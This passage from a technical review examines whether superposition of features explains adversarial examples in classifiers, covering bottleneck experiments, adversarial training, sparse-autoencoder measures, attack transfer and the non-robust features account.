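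At m = 2, W has only two columns, so both profiles are mixtures of the same two lists of ten numbers. They would often look alike even if the attack moved h in a random direction. Two random directions in a plane have an average absolute cosine of 0.64, and an attack that reaches its target has to move at least partly towards it, which excludes most of the negative values. The correlation of 0.89 should therefore be compared with 0.64, which it exceeds, rather than with zero. The built-in agreement weakens as m grows because the profiles can differ in more ways.

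At m = 10, the class directions give almost no predictions to test. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) describes a well-known regularity in trained classifiers. If there are at most m + 1 classes, training to near-zero loss moves the features of each class towards one corner of a regular simplex, which generalizes the equilateral triangle. With three classes, this is the 120-degree arrangement. With ten classes, every pair of directions has a cosine of −1/9, so wⱼ − wᵢ has zero inner product with the direction of any third class. The latent profile is then flat except at the original class and the target, and gives no information about the other eight.

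A network with a bottleneck is also artificial, since the experimenters force the classes to overlap. In another variant, Stevinson and colleagues replaced the bottleneck with weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. This is closer to ordinary practice, because weight decay can push a network towards using fewer dimensions without changing its architecture. But weight decay also affects all the other layers and the size of the scores, so it tests overlap less cleanly than changing m does.

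### Less overlap, but no more robustness

The toy networks became robust once every class had its own dimension, but the image classifiers did not. As Stevinson and colleagues widened the bottleneck on CIFAR-10, mean interference (the average absolute cosine between class directions) fell from about 0.6 to 0.12, but accuracy on attacked images stayed between 11.5% and 13.8% at every width.

The authors take this as evidence that lost capacity does not explain the vulnerability. A narrow bottleneck discards information, and if that loss made the classifier easy to fool, adding dimensions should have improved accuracy under attack. On this reading, the bottleneck changes the form of the attacks, as the profiles indicate, but not how often they succeed.

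But the same figures are evidence against the idea that overlap between class directions makes these classifiers vulnerable. The overlap fell by about four fifths with no gain in robustness, whereas removing it in the toy task almost eliminated adversarial examples. The overlap remaining at m = 10 is also of the harmless kind, since its mean of 0.12 is close to the 0.11 of a regular simplex, where interference is equal for every pair of classes and cannot change the order of the scores.

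The value at the other end is also unsurprising. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) describes how class directions spread out as far as they can when there are too many for a simplex. In a plane, ten directions would then be 36 degrees apart, with an average absolute cosine of 0.61. The measured interference runs from roughly the value for evenly spread directions in two dimensions to the value for a simplex, and any well-trained classifier should show much the same.

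The attack may have been too strong to reveal the difference that the superposition account predicts, since accuracies of 11.5% to 13.8% are close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The 2025 version includes weaker attacks on the ViT, and these do show a difference. When no pixel changed by more than 0.01, the classifiers kept 62% of their clean accuracy at m = 2 and 82% at m = 10. But the narrow classifiers were also much less accurate on clean images (54% compared with 81%). A classifier that is often wrong also tends to be less confident in its correct answers, which makes them easier to overturn, and dividing by clean accuracy does not correct for this.

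Even on these figures, a wide bottleneck gave little protection. The classifiers with m = 10 kept only 10.5% of their clean accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.05, and 0.2% when it could change by up to 0.1. Most of their vulnerability must come from something other than uneven overlap between the ten class directions.

The authors do not claim that superposition is necessary for adversarial examples, and the 2025 version includes a network trained on modular addition that is easy to attack even though its features are orthogonal. The relevant superposition may also be in earlier layers. A ViT represents edges, textures and parts of objects before it predicts a class, and there may be far more of these features than it has dimensions. The bottleneck experiments do not change those layers, so they cannot confirm this or rule it out.

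Stevinson and colleagues made a first attempt to look there, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a ViT trained on ImageNet. They replaced the activations of one layer at a time with the SAE's reconstruction, and tested on a set of clean images that the ViT had classified perfectly. In layers 2, 5 and 8, accuracy on these images stayed at 99%, and accuracy on attacked images rose from zero to at most 2%. In layer 11, accuracy fell to 86% on clean images and rose to 11% on attacked ones. The attacks therefore mostly still work when the activations are rewritten in terms of the SAE's learned directions. This makes it possible to study attacks feature by feature, but it doesn't show whether they use interference or simply activate the wrong features directly, since both kinds of attack would survive the reconstruction.

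### Transfer between image classifiers

The ViTs trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts tended to arrange the ten classes in a similar order within the bottleneck, with similar classes such as cats and dogs close together. According to the 2025 version, attacks also transferred more often between classifiers with narrower bottlenecks. The average transfer rate was 52% at m = 2 and 42% at m = 10 with pixel changes of at most 0.01, and 38% and 24% with changes of at most 0.1. The account predicts this trend, though the lower clean accuracy of the narrow classifiers may again have contributed. Many attacks still transferred at m = 10, where the classes form a simplex and so have no particular order for classifiers to share.

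The shared order disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues started from a stronger model, a ViT pretrained on about 14 million ImageNet images. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and added the same kind of bottleneck, and its accuracy was close to 100%. The class directions were now about equally spaced, but their order varied randomly between runs.

The authors attribute this to the classifiers' mistakes. Separate runs of a ViT trained only on CIFAR-10 often confuse the same classes, which leads each run to place those classes together. A nearly perfect classifier has no such confusions, so no order of the classes is better than another. This fits the toy results, where uncorrelated inputs did not determine the arrangement. It also limits the account, because the shared arrangement depends on the classifier being mediocre. If that arrangement were the main cause of transfer, attacks should transfer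 poorly between accurate classifiers.

Adversarial attacks often transfer well between networks. Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random initialization and reached about 95% accuracy. They looked for a single pixel change that, when applied to 20 images of one class, would make a network assign them all to another chosen class. These changes worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used to make them. Changes to the activations of a hidden layer hardly transferred at all, apart from some in the first layer. The failure of the activation attacks does not contradict the account of Stevinson and colleagues, which allows each network to have its own orientation. But the success of the pixel attacks suggests that accurate networks share weaknesses that do not depend on the order of classes in the last layer.

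Studies of transfer between different architectures have had mixed results. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found strong transfer between some closely related networks with standard training, such as a small and a large ViT, and attributed it to similar representations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that pairs of classifiers with standard training had almost no similarity in the parts of the input to which they were sensitive, and that attacks transferred weakly between them. Similarity and transfer were both much higher between adversarially trained classifiers, even across architectures. These results support the idea that attacks transfer between networks with similar sensitivities. They do not show that the similarity comes from superposition, since two networks that rely on the same few features would share weaknesses even if those features were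 at right angles.

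## Whether adversarial training reduces superposition

Nobody has a reliable way to set the amount of superposition in an ordinary network, so researchers have mostly trained networks to resist attacks and measured how superposition changes. If overlap between features makes a network easy to attack, this training should reduce the overlap. Elhage and colleagues saw this reduction in a brief test in 2022. Later studies compared standard and adversarially trained versions of the toy autoencoder, of image classifiers and of a language model. These studies measured superposition in different ways, and their results conflict on whether adversarial training reduces or increases it.

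Even a clear reduction in superposition would have two possible explanations. Adversarial training may reduce the overlap between features because attacks exploit it. Or it may make the network stop representing features that are easy to attack individually, in which case the overlap falls only because fewer features remain.

### Fewer features per dimension

Gorton and Lewis kept the toy autoencoder from their sparsity sweep, with n = 100 and m = 20. At each sparsity, they also trained a model on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs:

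L = ½L(x) + ½L(x + δ)

Here δ is a one-step gradient attack with a tenth of the input's norm. Both models at a given sparsity learn from the same kind of data, so the comparison avoids the main confound of the sweep.

The adversarially trained models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. The paper's formula for features per dimension divides ‖W‖²_F by n, but it must mean m. Gorton and Lewis treat values above 1 as the sign of superposition, yet a model that stored all 100 features at length 1 would score only 1 when dividing by n = 100, compared with 5 when dividing by m = 20.

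They also compared the overlap matrices WᵀW of a standard and a robust model. Mean interference, the average off-diagonal entry, was about twice as high in the standard model. This difference may largely reflect how many features each model represents. For r evenly spread features in m dimensions, the total squared overlap is at its lower bound, r(r − m)/m. With m = 20, the total is 40 for 40 features and 19.2 for 32, so removing a fifth of the features more than halves it.

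The robust models were often harder to attack than their features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis again suspect that the arrangement of the features is the cause, although they found very similar arrangements in the standard and robust models at each sparsity. Shorter feature vectors could also contribute. If every vector in the toy autoencoder becomes 10% shorter, features per dimension and the change that an attack causes in a raw reading both fall by 19%. The squared error from that change falls by 34%, so the model becomes more robust than the measure suggests, while the number of features and the angles between them stay the same.

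### Which features disappear

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* distinguishes dropped features from shortened ones. It uses the same autoencoder and training method, and counts a feature as dropped if its vector is shorter than 0.01. The adversarially trained models dropped more features than the standard ones at all four sparsities tested (0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90).

The study leaves out the other sparsities because the difference disappears there. At S = 0.7 and below, both kinds of model dropped most features. At S = 0.98 and above, both kept all of them, so adversarial training did not reduce the number of features. Excluding this range matters because superposition is greatest on very sparse data, and many real features are probably very sparse. The sweep by Gorton and Lewis does not reach this range.

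The study's main experiment uses the existing idea of non-robust features, which predict the answer but which a small attack can destroy. It fixes in advance which of the 100 features should be non-robust, multiplying the values of 30 robust features by 6.0 and those of the 70 non-robust features by 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly those 70 features at every sparsity. The standard models dropped no features at S = 0.88 and 0.90, so at those sparsities adversarial training clearly caused the other models to drop theirs.

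However, the choice of amplitudes partly guarantees this outcome. The attacker can change an input by a tenth of the average input norm, which is about 1.4 at S = 0.78 and 0.95 at S = 0.90, while no non-robust feature has an amplitude above 0.2. An attacker could typically erase every active non-robust feature in an input with about half of the allowed change.

A model should drop such weak features even when nothing overlaps. Suppose that a feature of strength x has a dimension to itself. If a is the squared length of its vector, between 0 and 1, the model reads the feature as ax. An attacker who shifts the feature by ε in the more harmful direction causes an error of

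(1 − a)x + aε

Under attack, storing the feature fully (a = 1) leaves an error of ε and ignoring it (a = 0) leaves an error of x, so the model has a lower error if it ignores any feature weaker than the attack. With x = 0.2 and ε = 1, the squared error, averaged equally over clean and attacked inputs, is 0.5 if the model stores the feature and 0.04 if it ignores it.

The study proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, so that fewer features remain. This may well happen in the toy model. But the network would then become robust because it lost fragile features, and the fall in superposition would be a side effect. This mechanism does not support the claim that overlap between features made the network vulnerable.

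With equal amplitudes, the study finds that the dropped features had more interference than the kept ones, which would support that claim, but the analysis has several problems. The study defines the 20-by-20 matrix WWᵀ, which compares hidden neurons, whereas the overlaps between features are in the 100-by-100 matrix WᵀW. Its calculation presumably used WᵀW, since it reports separate averages for kept and dropped features. It also scales all feature vectors to length 1 before comparing them. A dropped feature's vector was shorter than 0.01, so its direction is mostly a remnant of training and is poor evidence of why the model dropped the feature.

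The evidence that the surviving features form opposite pairs is also weak. The study adds up each feature's inner products with all the others and treats a total near −1 as a sign that the feature has one partner pointing the opposite way. But whenever a set of unit vectors sums to zero, every vector has a total of exactly −1. The pentagon, for example, gives 2 × 0.31 − 2 × 0.81 = −1. The individual inner products would show which arrangement the models had learned.

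### Robust classifiers trained on ImageNet

Nobody can calculate features per dimension for a real classifier, so Gorton and Lewis turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used ResNet-18 classifiers that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet and released in 2020. One had standard training, and the others had adversarial training with perturbations of L2 norm up to 1, 3 or 5. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the outputs of each network's four stages, with eight learned directions per dimension.

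Some of these were TopK SAEs, which reconstruct each activation vector from only its k strongest SAE features, so networks can be compared at the same sparsity. With k set to 8, 16 or 32, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

Gorton and Lewis take a lower SAE error as a sign of less superposition. A network with less superposition has fewer features for the SAE to learn. It should also have fewer features active at once, so a fixed k leaves out less. And when feature directions overlap less, the SAE can more easily identify which features are active. Gorton and Lewis could not think of any other change in a network that would lower the error.

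The paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, but those are the widths of the larger ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has stages of 64, 128, 256 and 512 dimensions. The mistake doesn't affect the comparison between networks, since they all have the same widths. But the SAEs are less sparse relative to those widths than the paper's figures imply, because 32 active features is half the number of dimensions in the first stage rather than an eighth.

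A second experiment counted how many SAE features were active on clean and attacked images. One of the attacks was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by ε in a single step. The table gives the average counts, with the ratio to clean images in brackets.

| Part of the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 (1.28) | 40.4 (1.12) |
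| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 (1.29) | 42.1 (1.28) |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 (1.10) | 75.9 (1.23) |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 (1.03) | 101.5 (1.39) |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 (1.02) | 351.4 (2.79) |

In September 2025, Gorton and Lewis corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference. The counts now show a peak increase of 2.8 times for PGD, though the paper's text still describes a peak increase of 2 to 4 times, depending on the attack. With FGSM, the increase is largest near the input and almost disappears by the last stage.

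The PGD counts fit the idea that an attack activates many interfering features, which then disturb later layers. The FGSM counts fit it less well, because one-step attacks also fool most undefended classifiers. A simpler explanation for the PGD result is that an SAE trained on ordinary activations may need more features to describe unusual ones, whatever made them unusual. PGD can keep raising the loss long after the prediction has changed, which can push the last stage's activations far outside their normal range. Clean images with equally large activations would be a useful comparison.

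### What else lowers the SAE error

The main alternative explanation for the lower SAE error is that the activations of robust networks vary mostly along fewer dimensions. Suppose that a layer has 512 dimensions and exactly 512 features, all at right angles, so that there is no superposition. If the variance of feature j is proportional to 1/j, an SAE that uses only the 32 features with the most variance misses 40% of the total variance. If the variance is proportional to 1/j^1.5 instead, it misses only 10%. Gorton and Lewis standardized the activations of each network before training the SAEs, but this doesn't remove differences in how the variance is distributed over directions.

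Adversarial training does seem to have this kind of effect. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) found that standard image classifiers are sensitive to high-rank features of an image, roughly its fine detail, while adversarially trained ones rely more on low-rank features, which remain when the image is approximated by a few broad patterns. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli generated images that a network assigns to a given class with over 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, these images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had images that varied along fewer dimensions. Both studies concern inputs rather than activations, but a network that responds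 to fewer input directions could easily have simpler activations too.

The closest evidence comes from a language model experiment in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026). Elimadi continued training two copies of GPT-2 Small from the same checkpoint, on the same billion tokens of text. One copy had standard training, while the other was also trained on PGD attacks on the vectors that represent the input words. An attack raised the loss of the standard copy by 1.64 and that of the adversarially trained copy by 0.36.

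Elimadi trained three SAEs on the same layer of each copy. Each SAE had 12,288 learned directions for 768 dimensions and an average of 32 active features per token. The SAEs' mean squared error was 2.65% lower for the robust copy, and about 12% lower after normalizing the activations. Both copies scored above 99% on a task that involved choosing which of two people in a sentence receives something. At the relevant words, 1,196 SAE features were active in the robust copy and 1,612 in the standard one.

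This agrees with the result for ResNet-18. Elimadi also measured how the variance of the activations was distributed over directions, without using an SAE, and found that it fell off faster with stronger adversarial training. The paper presents this as confirmation that the SAE results are not an artefact. But the alternative explanation also requires a faster fall-off, which can lower the SAE error without any change in superposition.

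An SAE can even have zero error while getting the features wrong. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. The first has its own axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis. If the three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activations are (0.5, 0.2). The SAE assigns the features strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which reproduce the activations exactly. So the error is zero even though two features have mostly cancelled out, which is severe interference. Cui and colleagues prove that SAEs recover the true features when these are extremely sparse, but otherwise this is not guaranteed.

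A control using SAEs with random directions would help to show whether robust networks have lower reconstruction error because their activations are simpler or because their learned features overlap less. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random initialization scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations. If such SAEs also reconstruct the activations of robust networks better than those of standard networks, the lower error probably comes from simpler activations.

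### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use SAEs in another way. They add up the strength of each SAE feature over many inputs and divide by the total for all SAE features. This gives feature i a share pᵢ of the activation, and the shares add up to 1. The number of effective features is

F = exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

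H is the Shannon entropy, which is higher when the shares are more equal. The paper's measure of superposition is ψ = F/N, where N is the number of neurons in the layer.

If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, H is 1.28 and F is about 3.6. In a layer with two neurons, ψ is then about 1.8, so the layer is equivalent to one with about 1.8 times as many neurons and no interference.

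Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy autoencoders with 20 features and five hidden neurons, at sparsities from 0.001 to 0.999. They trained an SAE on each model's activations, and the resulting values of ψ had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values from the models' own weights. The squared Frobenius norm of the SAE's weights did not work, because the SAE's sparsity penalty changes the size of those weights.

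Bereska and colleagues also checked whether the feature count simply rises with the size of the SAE. On a task with a limited number of meaningful features, the count levelled off as the SAE grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, it kept growing because the SAE split single features into several. They therefore recommend using the measure only to compare networks under identical settings.

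The measure has an important limitation as a test of vulnerability because it ignores the directions of the features. In the pentagon example, if the network uses all five features equally, F is 5 and ψ is 2.5, the same as features per dimension. If one feature has a share of 0.8 and the others have 0.05 each, F falls to 2.2 and ψ to 1.1. The directions have not changed, so an attacker who can activate the rare features can still use the same attacks. In the toy models, sparsity affected both the use of features and their overlap, which helps explain the high correlation. Adversarial training may affect use and overlap differently.

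### More features on easy tasks, fewer on hard ones

Bereska and colleagues applied the measure to adversarially trained image classifiers, from networks with a single hidden layer to ResNet-18. They used images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, and varied the number of classes from two to ten, the size of the networks, and the attack size ε used in training, with stated values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They trained a separate SAE for each layer, with four learned directions per dimension.

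Adversarial training raised the number of effective features in some networks and lowered it in others, although one would expect it to fall in all of them if superposition causes vulnerability. With two classes, the number generally rose, sometimes doubling. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%, most in early layers. With three classes, it often rose under weak adversarial training and fell under strong training. Results shifted towards a reduction on Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two simple datasets.

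Network size had the opposite effect to task difficulty. Adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in single-layer networks with only eight hidden units or eight convolutional filters, regardless of the number of classes, but increased it in those with 512 units or 64 filters, even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold. This growth disappeared when the network was a quarter of its normal width.

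Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect of adversarial training depends on a network's capacity. A network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network without it has to drop some features. They say the findings contradict the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability.

The pattern in the small networks is fairly consistent, but the size of the effects is hard to interpret. The study summarizes them by fitting a line to the number of effective features as ε increases, pooling counts from clean images and from images attacked at the same ε as in training. Gorton and Lewis found that attacks can themselves activate more SAE features, so a rising line may partly reflect stronger attacks on the test images instead of a change in the network. The separate curves for clean images are better evidence, though the gap between the clean and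 attacked counts varied in ways the study could not explain.

The average for a whole network also gives more weight to layers with more parameters. In ResNet-18, the last stage, where the count grew, has about three quarters of the parameters. The early layers, where the count fell, hardly affect the average.

The attack sizes for CIFAR-10 are also unclear. The stated PGD setting is ten steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 0.078 from its starting value, less than the smallest stated ε of 0.1. The usual ε for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. The reported slopes also suggest smaller attacks. At normal width, the fitted line implies that the number of effective features grows by nearly 60 times its original value per unit of ε. At ε = 0.3 it would be about 18 times the original, but no layer was reported to grow more than fourfold. The slope and the reported growth agree if the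 largest ε was about 0.05. This would not change the direction of the effect, but it makes the CIFAR-10 results hard to compare with those for the simpler datasets.

### Whether the results conflict

The two SAE measures can move in opposite directions, so the studies need not contradict each other. Suppose that a standard network has 100 features, used equally often and with equal strength, of which 16 are active on each input. After adversarial training it has 200 such features, of which eight are active on each input. The number of effective features has doubled, so by the first measure superposition has increased. But a TopK SAE with k = 8 can now represent every active feature, where before it had to leave out half of them, so its error falls and by the second measure superposition has decreased.

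This example contradicts Gorton and Lewis's assumption that a network with more features in total also has more active at once. Nobody has shown that adversarial training has the effect described in the example, but the example is a reason to treat a low SAE error at fixed sparsity as evidence about the number of features active on each input, not the total number.

The tasks differ too. ImageNet is a hard task for a network as small as ResNet-18, so the classifiers that Gorton and Lewis studied may lack spare capacity. The same is probably true of GPT-2 Small, which has to predict all kinds of text. If so, Bereska and colleagues would expect a reduction in both cases. But they do not define in advance how hard a task must be, for a network of a given size, before the effect changes direction, so either result on ImageNet could be made to fit their account.

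Two fairly easy experiments would settle much of this. They would calculate the number of effective features in the publicly available robust ImageNet classifiers and in adversarially trained toy autoencoders, where the number of features per dimension is known to fall. If the number of effective features rose in the autoencoders, the disagreement would come from the measure. If it fell, the increases on easy image tasks would be more likely to be real.

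A real increase in superposition would be a serious problem for the idea that robustness always requires less of it. Overlap could still cause adversarial examples, because its effect depends on how the features are arranged as well as on how much they overlap. The three-class network with directions 120 degrees apart, for example, has overlap but no adversarial examples. A robust network could therefore have more features than a standard one, arranged so that their interference does less harm.

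### Changing superposition directly

Even with an accurate measure of superposition, experiments with adversarial training cannot show whether superposition causes vulnerability, because adversarial training also changes which features a network uses and how strongly it responds to them. To test whether superposition is a cause, researchers would have to change how much features overlap by some other means and then attack the network.

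It is hard to change how features overlap without changing anything else. Getting below the lower bound on total overlap requires dropping features, which may remove fragile ones, or widening the layer, which adds capacity. The cleanest option is to keep the number of features and the width fixed and change only how the overlap is distributed, for example with a training penalty on the overlaps that an attacker could exploit most easily. Clean accuracy would have to stay the same, and the attacks would have to be strong enough to rule out gradient masking.

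Existing interventions don't meet these conditions. In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) added a penalty that pushes a layer's activations into a low-dimensional subspace. Their networks became more robust to adversarial noise without adversarial training, and slightly more accurate. If the networks had kept all their features, representing them in fewer dimensions should have increased superposition and made the networks easier to attack. They suggest that the subspaces leave out non-robust features. Their work predates AutoAttack, a set of attacks from 2020 that is now a standard test of robust accuracy, so the gain may be smaller than it seemed.

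*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) compares ordinary features from pretrained image networks with monosemantic ones, which each respond to a single concept. In one comparison, an SAE produced the monosemantic features, and a simple classifier was trained on each set. On 100 ImageNet classes with 90% of the training labels corrupted, accuracy was 45.9% with the SAE features and 34.4% with the ordinary ones. With correct labels, the two were almost equal. Separating features helped here, but wrong training labels are a very different problem from an attacker who changes the input.

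Bereska and colleagues propose limiting superposition through the architecture and then measuring robustness. The architecture could, for instance, use softmax linear units, an activation function designed to make neurons respond to single features. Shi and colleagues describe another candidate, a 2026 method by Kong and colleagues that splits each neuron into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant. It made neurons less polysemantic and improved accuracy, but splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well. A test of the method's effect on adversarial robustness would therefore need random splitting as a control and a direct measurement of the overlap between features.

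## Adversarial examples without superposition

A network without superposition might still have adversarial examples. In the 2025 version of their paper, Stevinson and colleagues offer a possible case, a modular addition network that is easy to attack even though its features are at right angles. They conclude that superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary. That conclusion is right, but the addition network is a less clear example than it seems, and older explanations of adversarial examples provide clearer ones.

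### Adding numbers with waves

The network takes two whole numbers a and b between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in the number's position and zeros elsewhere. An embedding matrix turns each list into 100 activations, and three hidden layers of 200 ReLU neurons compute the answer from both sets. The trained network got every test sum right.

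The embedding stores each number as points on waves. For about seven frequencies ω, all of the form 2πf/113 with f a whole number, it holds cos(ωa) and sin(ωa). The hidden layers combine these values through rules such as

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

In an idealized version of the algorithm, the score of a candidate answer c is the sum of cos(ω(a + b − c)) over the frequencies ω. All the cosines equal 1 at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. Seven frequencies give 14 features per number, which easily fit at right angles to each other in 100 dimensions.

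Stevinson and colleagues attacked the network by changing the entries in the list for a, allowing fractions, and left the list for b unchanged. The successful changes consisted mainly of waves at the frequencies the network used, and none of them fooled networks that had learned different frequencies. For the sum 0 + 0, PGD succeeded with a change of length 0.17. An attack they built by hand from cosine waves at the network's frequencies, without using gradients, needed a length of 0.22. Other changes had to be longer: 0.97 for changing a single entry, 2.04 for random noise, and 6.20 for shifting every entry equally.

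The idealized algorithm accounts for most of these numbers. If the correct answer leads its closest rival by M, the smallest successful change has length √(M/113). Seven random frequencies typically give a lead of about 3, and so a length of about 0.16. Adding one other number to the list should work only once its strength reaches 1, equal to that of the original. An equal shift of every entry should do nothing, because a wave sums to zero over whole cycles. (One appendix describes the attack as a change to the embedding, but the lengths fit a change to the list.)

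Certified training aims to guarantee that no change within a set limit alters the answer. It raised robust accuracy from 0% to 96% against changes of up to 0.002 per entry. Larger attacks still succeeded, using the same frequencies as before.

Whether this network is free of superposition depends on what one counts as a feature. If the features are sines and cosines, there are 14 of them and they don't overlap. But one could equally count the 113 numbers as features. These share 100 dimensions, and mostly just 14 of those, so their directions overlap heavily, yet a decoder can still recover which number is present. That meets the definition of superposition that Stevinson and colleagues adopt. On this count, the attack is an ordinary interference attack, which adds a little of many numbers that never occur together. The authors note the resemblance and remark that both kinds of vulnerability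 depend on the input being sparse.

### Small effects that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They argued that networks behave almost linearly, and that a linear function of many inputs is easy to shift. If a score is w·x and no input may change by more than ε, the attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the score rises by

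ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

A colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input values. If their weights are equal in size, an attacker can choose the sign of each change so that all 3,072 contributions add up. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, typically leaving the equivalent of about 55 contributions, so choosing the signs makes the change about 55 times as effective. The main evidence for this explanation is that a single step along the sign of the gradient is often enough to change a network's label. In the best-known example, such a step made a network label a panda as a gibbon.

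In the superposition account, interference is also a sum of many small contributions, but the account explains why some of the weights are wrong. In the largest-sum task, a linear network whose class directions were at right angles had no adversarial examples, so linearity alone doesn't produce them. The network must also respond to something the correct answer doesn't depend on, and overlap between features is one way this can happen.

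### Predictive features that people ignore

A network can also respond to such things because they help it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. They use "feature" for any function f of the input, whether or not a network represents it as a direction. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

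E[y·f(x)] > 0

and robust if this still holds under the worst allowed change:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose that a classifier has two inputs. In the first class, x₁ averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and x₂ averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the second class, the averages are −1 and −0.1, with the same standard deviations. The most accurate classifier weights each input by its average divided by its variance, so it computes x₁ + 40x₂ and is right 98.7% of the time. An attack of length 0.2 cuts its accuracy to 9%, because it can reverse the sign of x₂. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 84% of the time, and 79% under the same attack.

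This is a cleaner example of vulnerability without superposition than the addition network. It has two features, each with its own dimension. If people judge the class by x₁ alone, they will see every successful attack on x₂ as an adversarial example.

To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues chose a different label for each training image, changed the image slightly so that a standard classifier gave it that label, and stored it under the new label. A picture of a dog, for example, still looked like a dog but was now labelled as a horse. They then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary ones. In one version, they chose the new labels at random. In the other, they always relabelled a given class as the same other class, so the visible content consistently predicted the wrong label.

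Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. They also tried attacks built to fool one network but not others trained the same way, a method Preetum Nakkiran introduced in 2019. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary test images. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

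| Training images | CIFAR-10, original | Restricted ImageNet, original | CIFAR-10, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| Attacked, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 | 62.0 |
| Attacked, each class relabelled as one other | 43.7 | 64.4 | 33.4 |
| Attacks built not to transfer, random labels | – | – | 11.3 |
| Attacks built not to transfer, each class relabelled as one other | – | – | 7.8 |

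When the labels were random, faint traces of visible features may have leaked into the attacks and helped a little. Leakage is much less likely to explain the second version, because a network that relied on visible content there would have been wrong nearly every time.

The non-robust features explanation is about the data, while superposition is about how a network stores what it has learned, so both can be true. But they differ on what would make a network robust. If non-robust features are the main cause, a network wide enough to give every feature its own dimension would still be vulnerable, as the two-input classifier is. The image classifiers with wide bottlenecks also remained vulnerable, which fits this prediction, although their earlier layers may still have had superposition.

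Changing only the training data can also improve robustness. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained features used by an adversarially trained network. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, ordinary training on such images gave 42.2% robust accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 3/255, compared with 3.7% for ordinary images. But at 8/255 it gave only 2.0%, while adversarial training gave 61.6%. A proponent of the superposition explanation could answer that a dataset with fewer features requires less superposition.

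### What the mislabelled images teach a network

Gorton and Lewis explain the mislabelled-image result by saying that attacks encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". The pentagon lets us check how far interference could produce this result.

Suppose that each feature stands for one class and that a linear network A reads them with the pentagon's overlaps. Averaged over the other four classes, its best attack towards class 1 adds a multiple of

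(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

to the input. If the labels are random, only this pattern distinguishes the training inputs labelled 1. A linear network B trained on them therefore learns weights for class 1 proportional to the pattern, and the same holds for the other classes. B ends up computing the same scores as A, up to scale. Given an ordinary input in which only feature 1 is active, it scores class 1 highest and is right.

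If we remove the part of each attack that raises the target class's own feature, what remains is mostly interference. The pattern for class 1 becomes (0, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). On the same ordinary input, B gives class 1 a score of 0 and classes 2 and 5 a score of 0.31, so it misclassifies the input, as it does every input with a single active feature. Everything B learns about ordinary data comes from the direct part of the attack, and interference only adds errors.

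Superposition is therefore compatible with the result but isn't needed to explain it. Without any overlap, each attack raises the target class's feature and lowers the feature of the class it starts from. The average pattern for class 1 is then (1, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), and B learns just as well from it. Ilyas and colleagues note that their definition of a useful non-robust feature would include a useful robust feature mixed with a useless fragile one. An attacker could exploit the useless part, but a network trained on such attacks would not do well on ordinary images. The networks in the experiment did, so the attacks must have carried real information about the target class.

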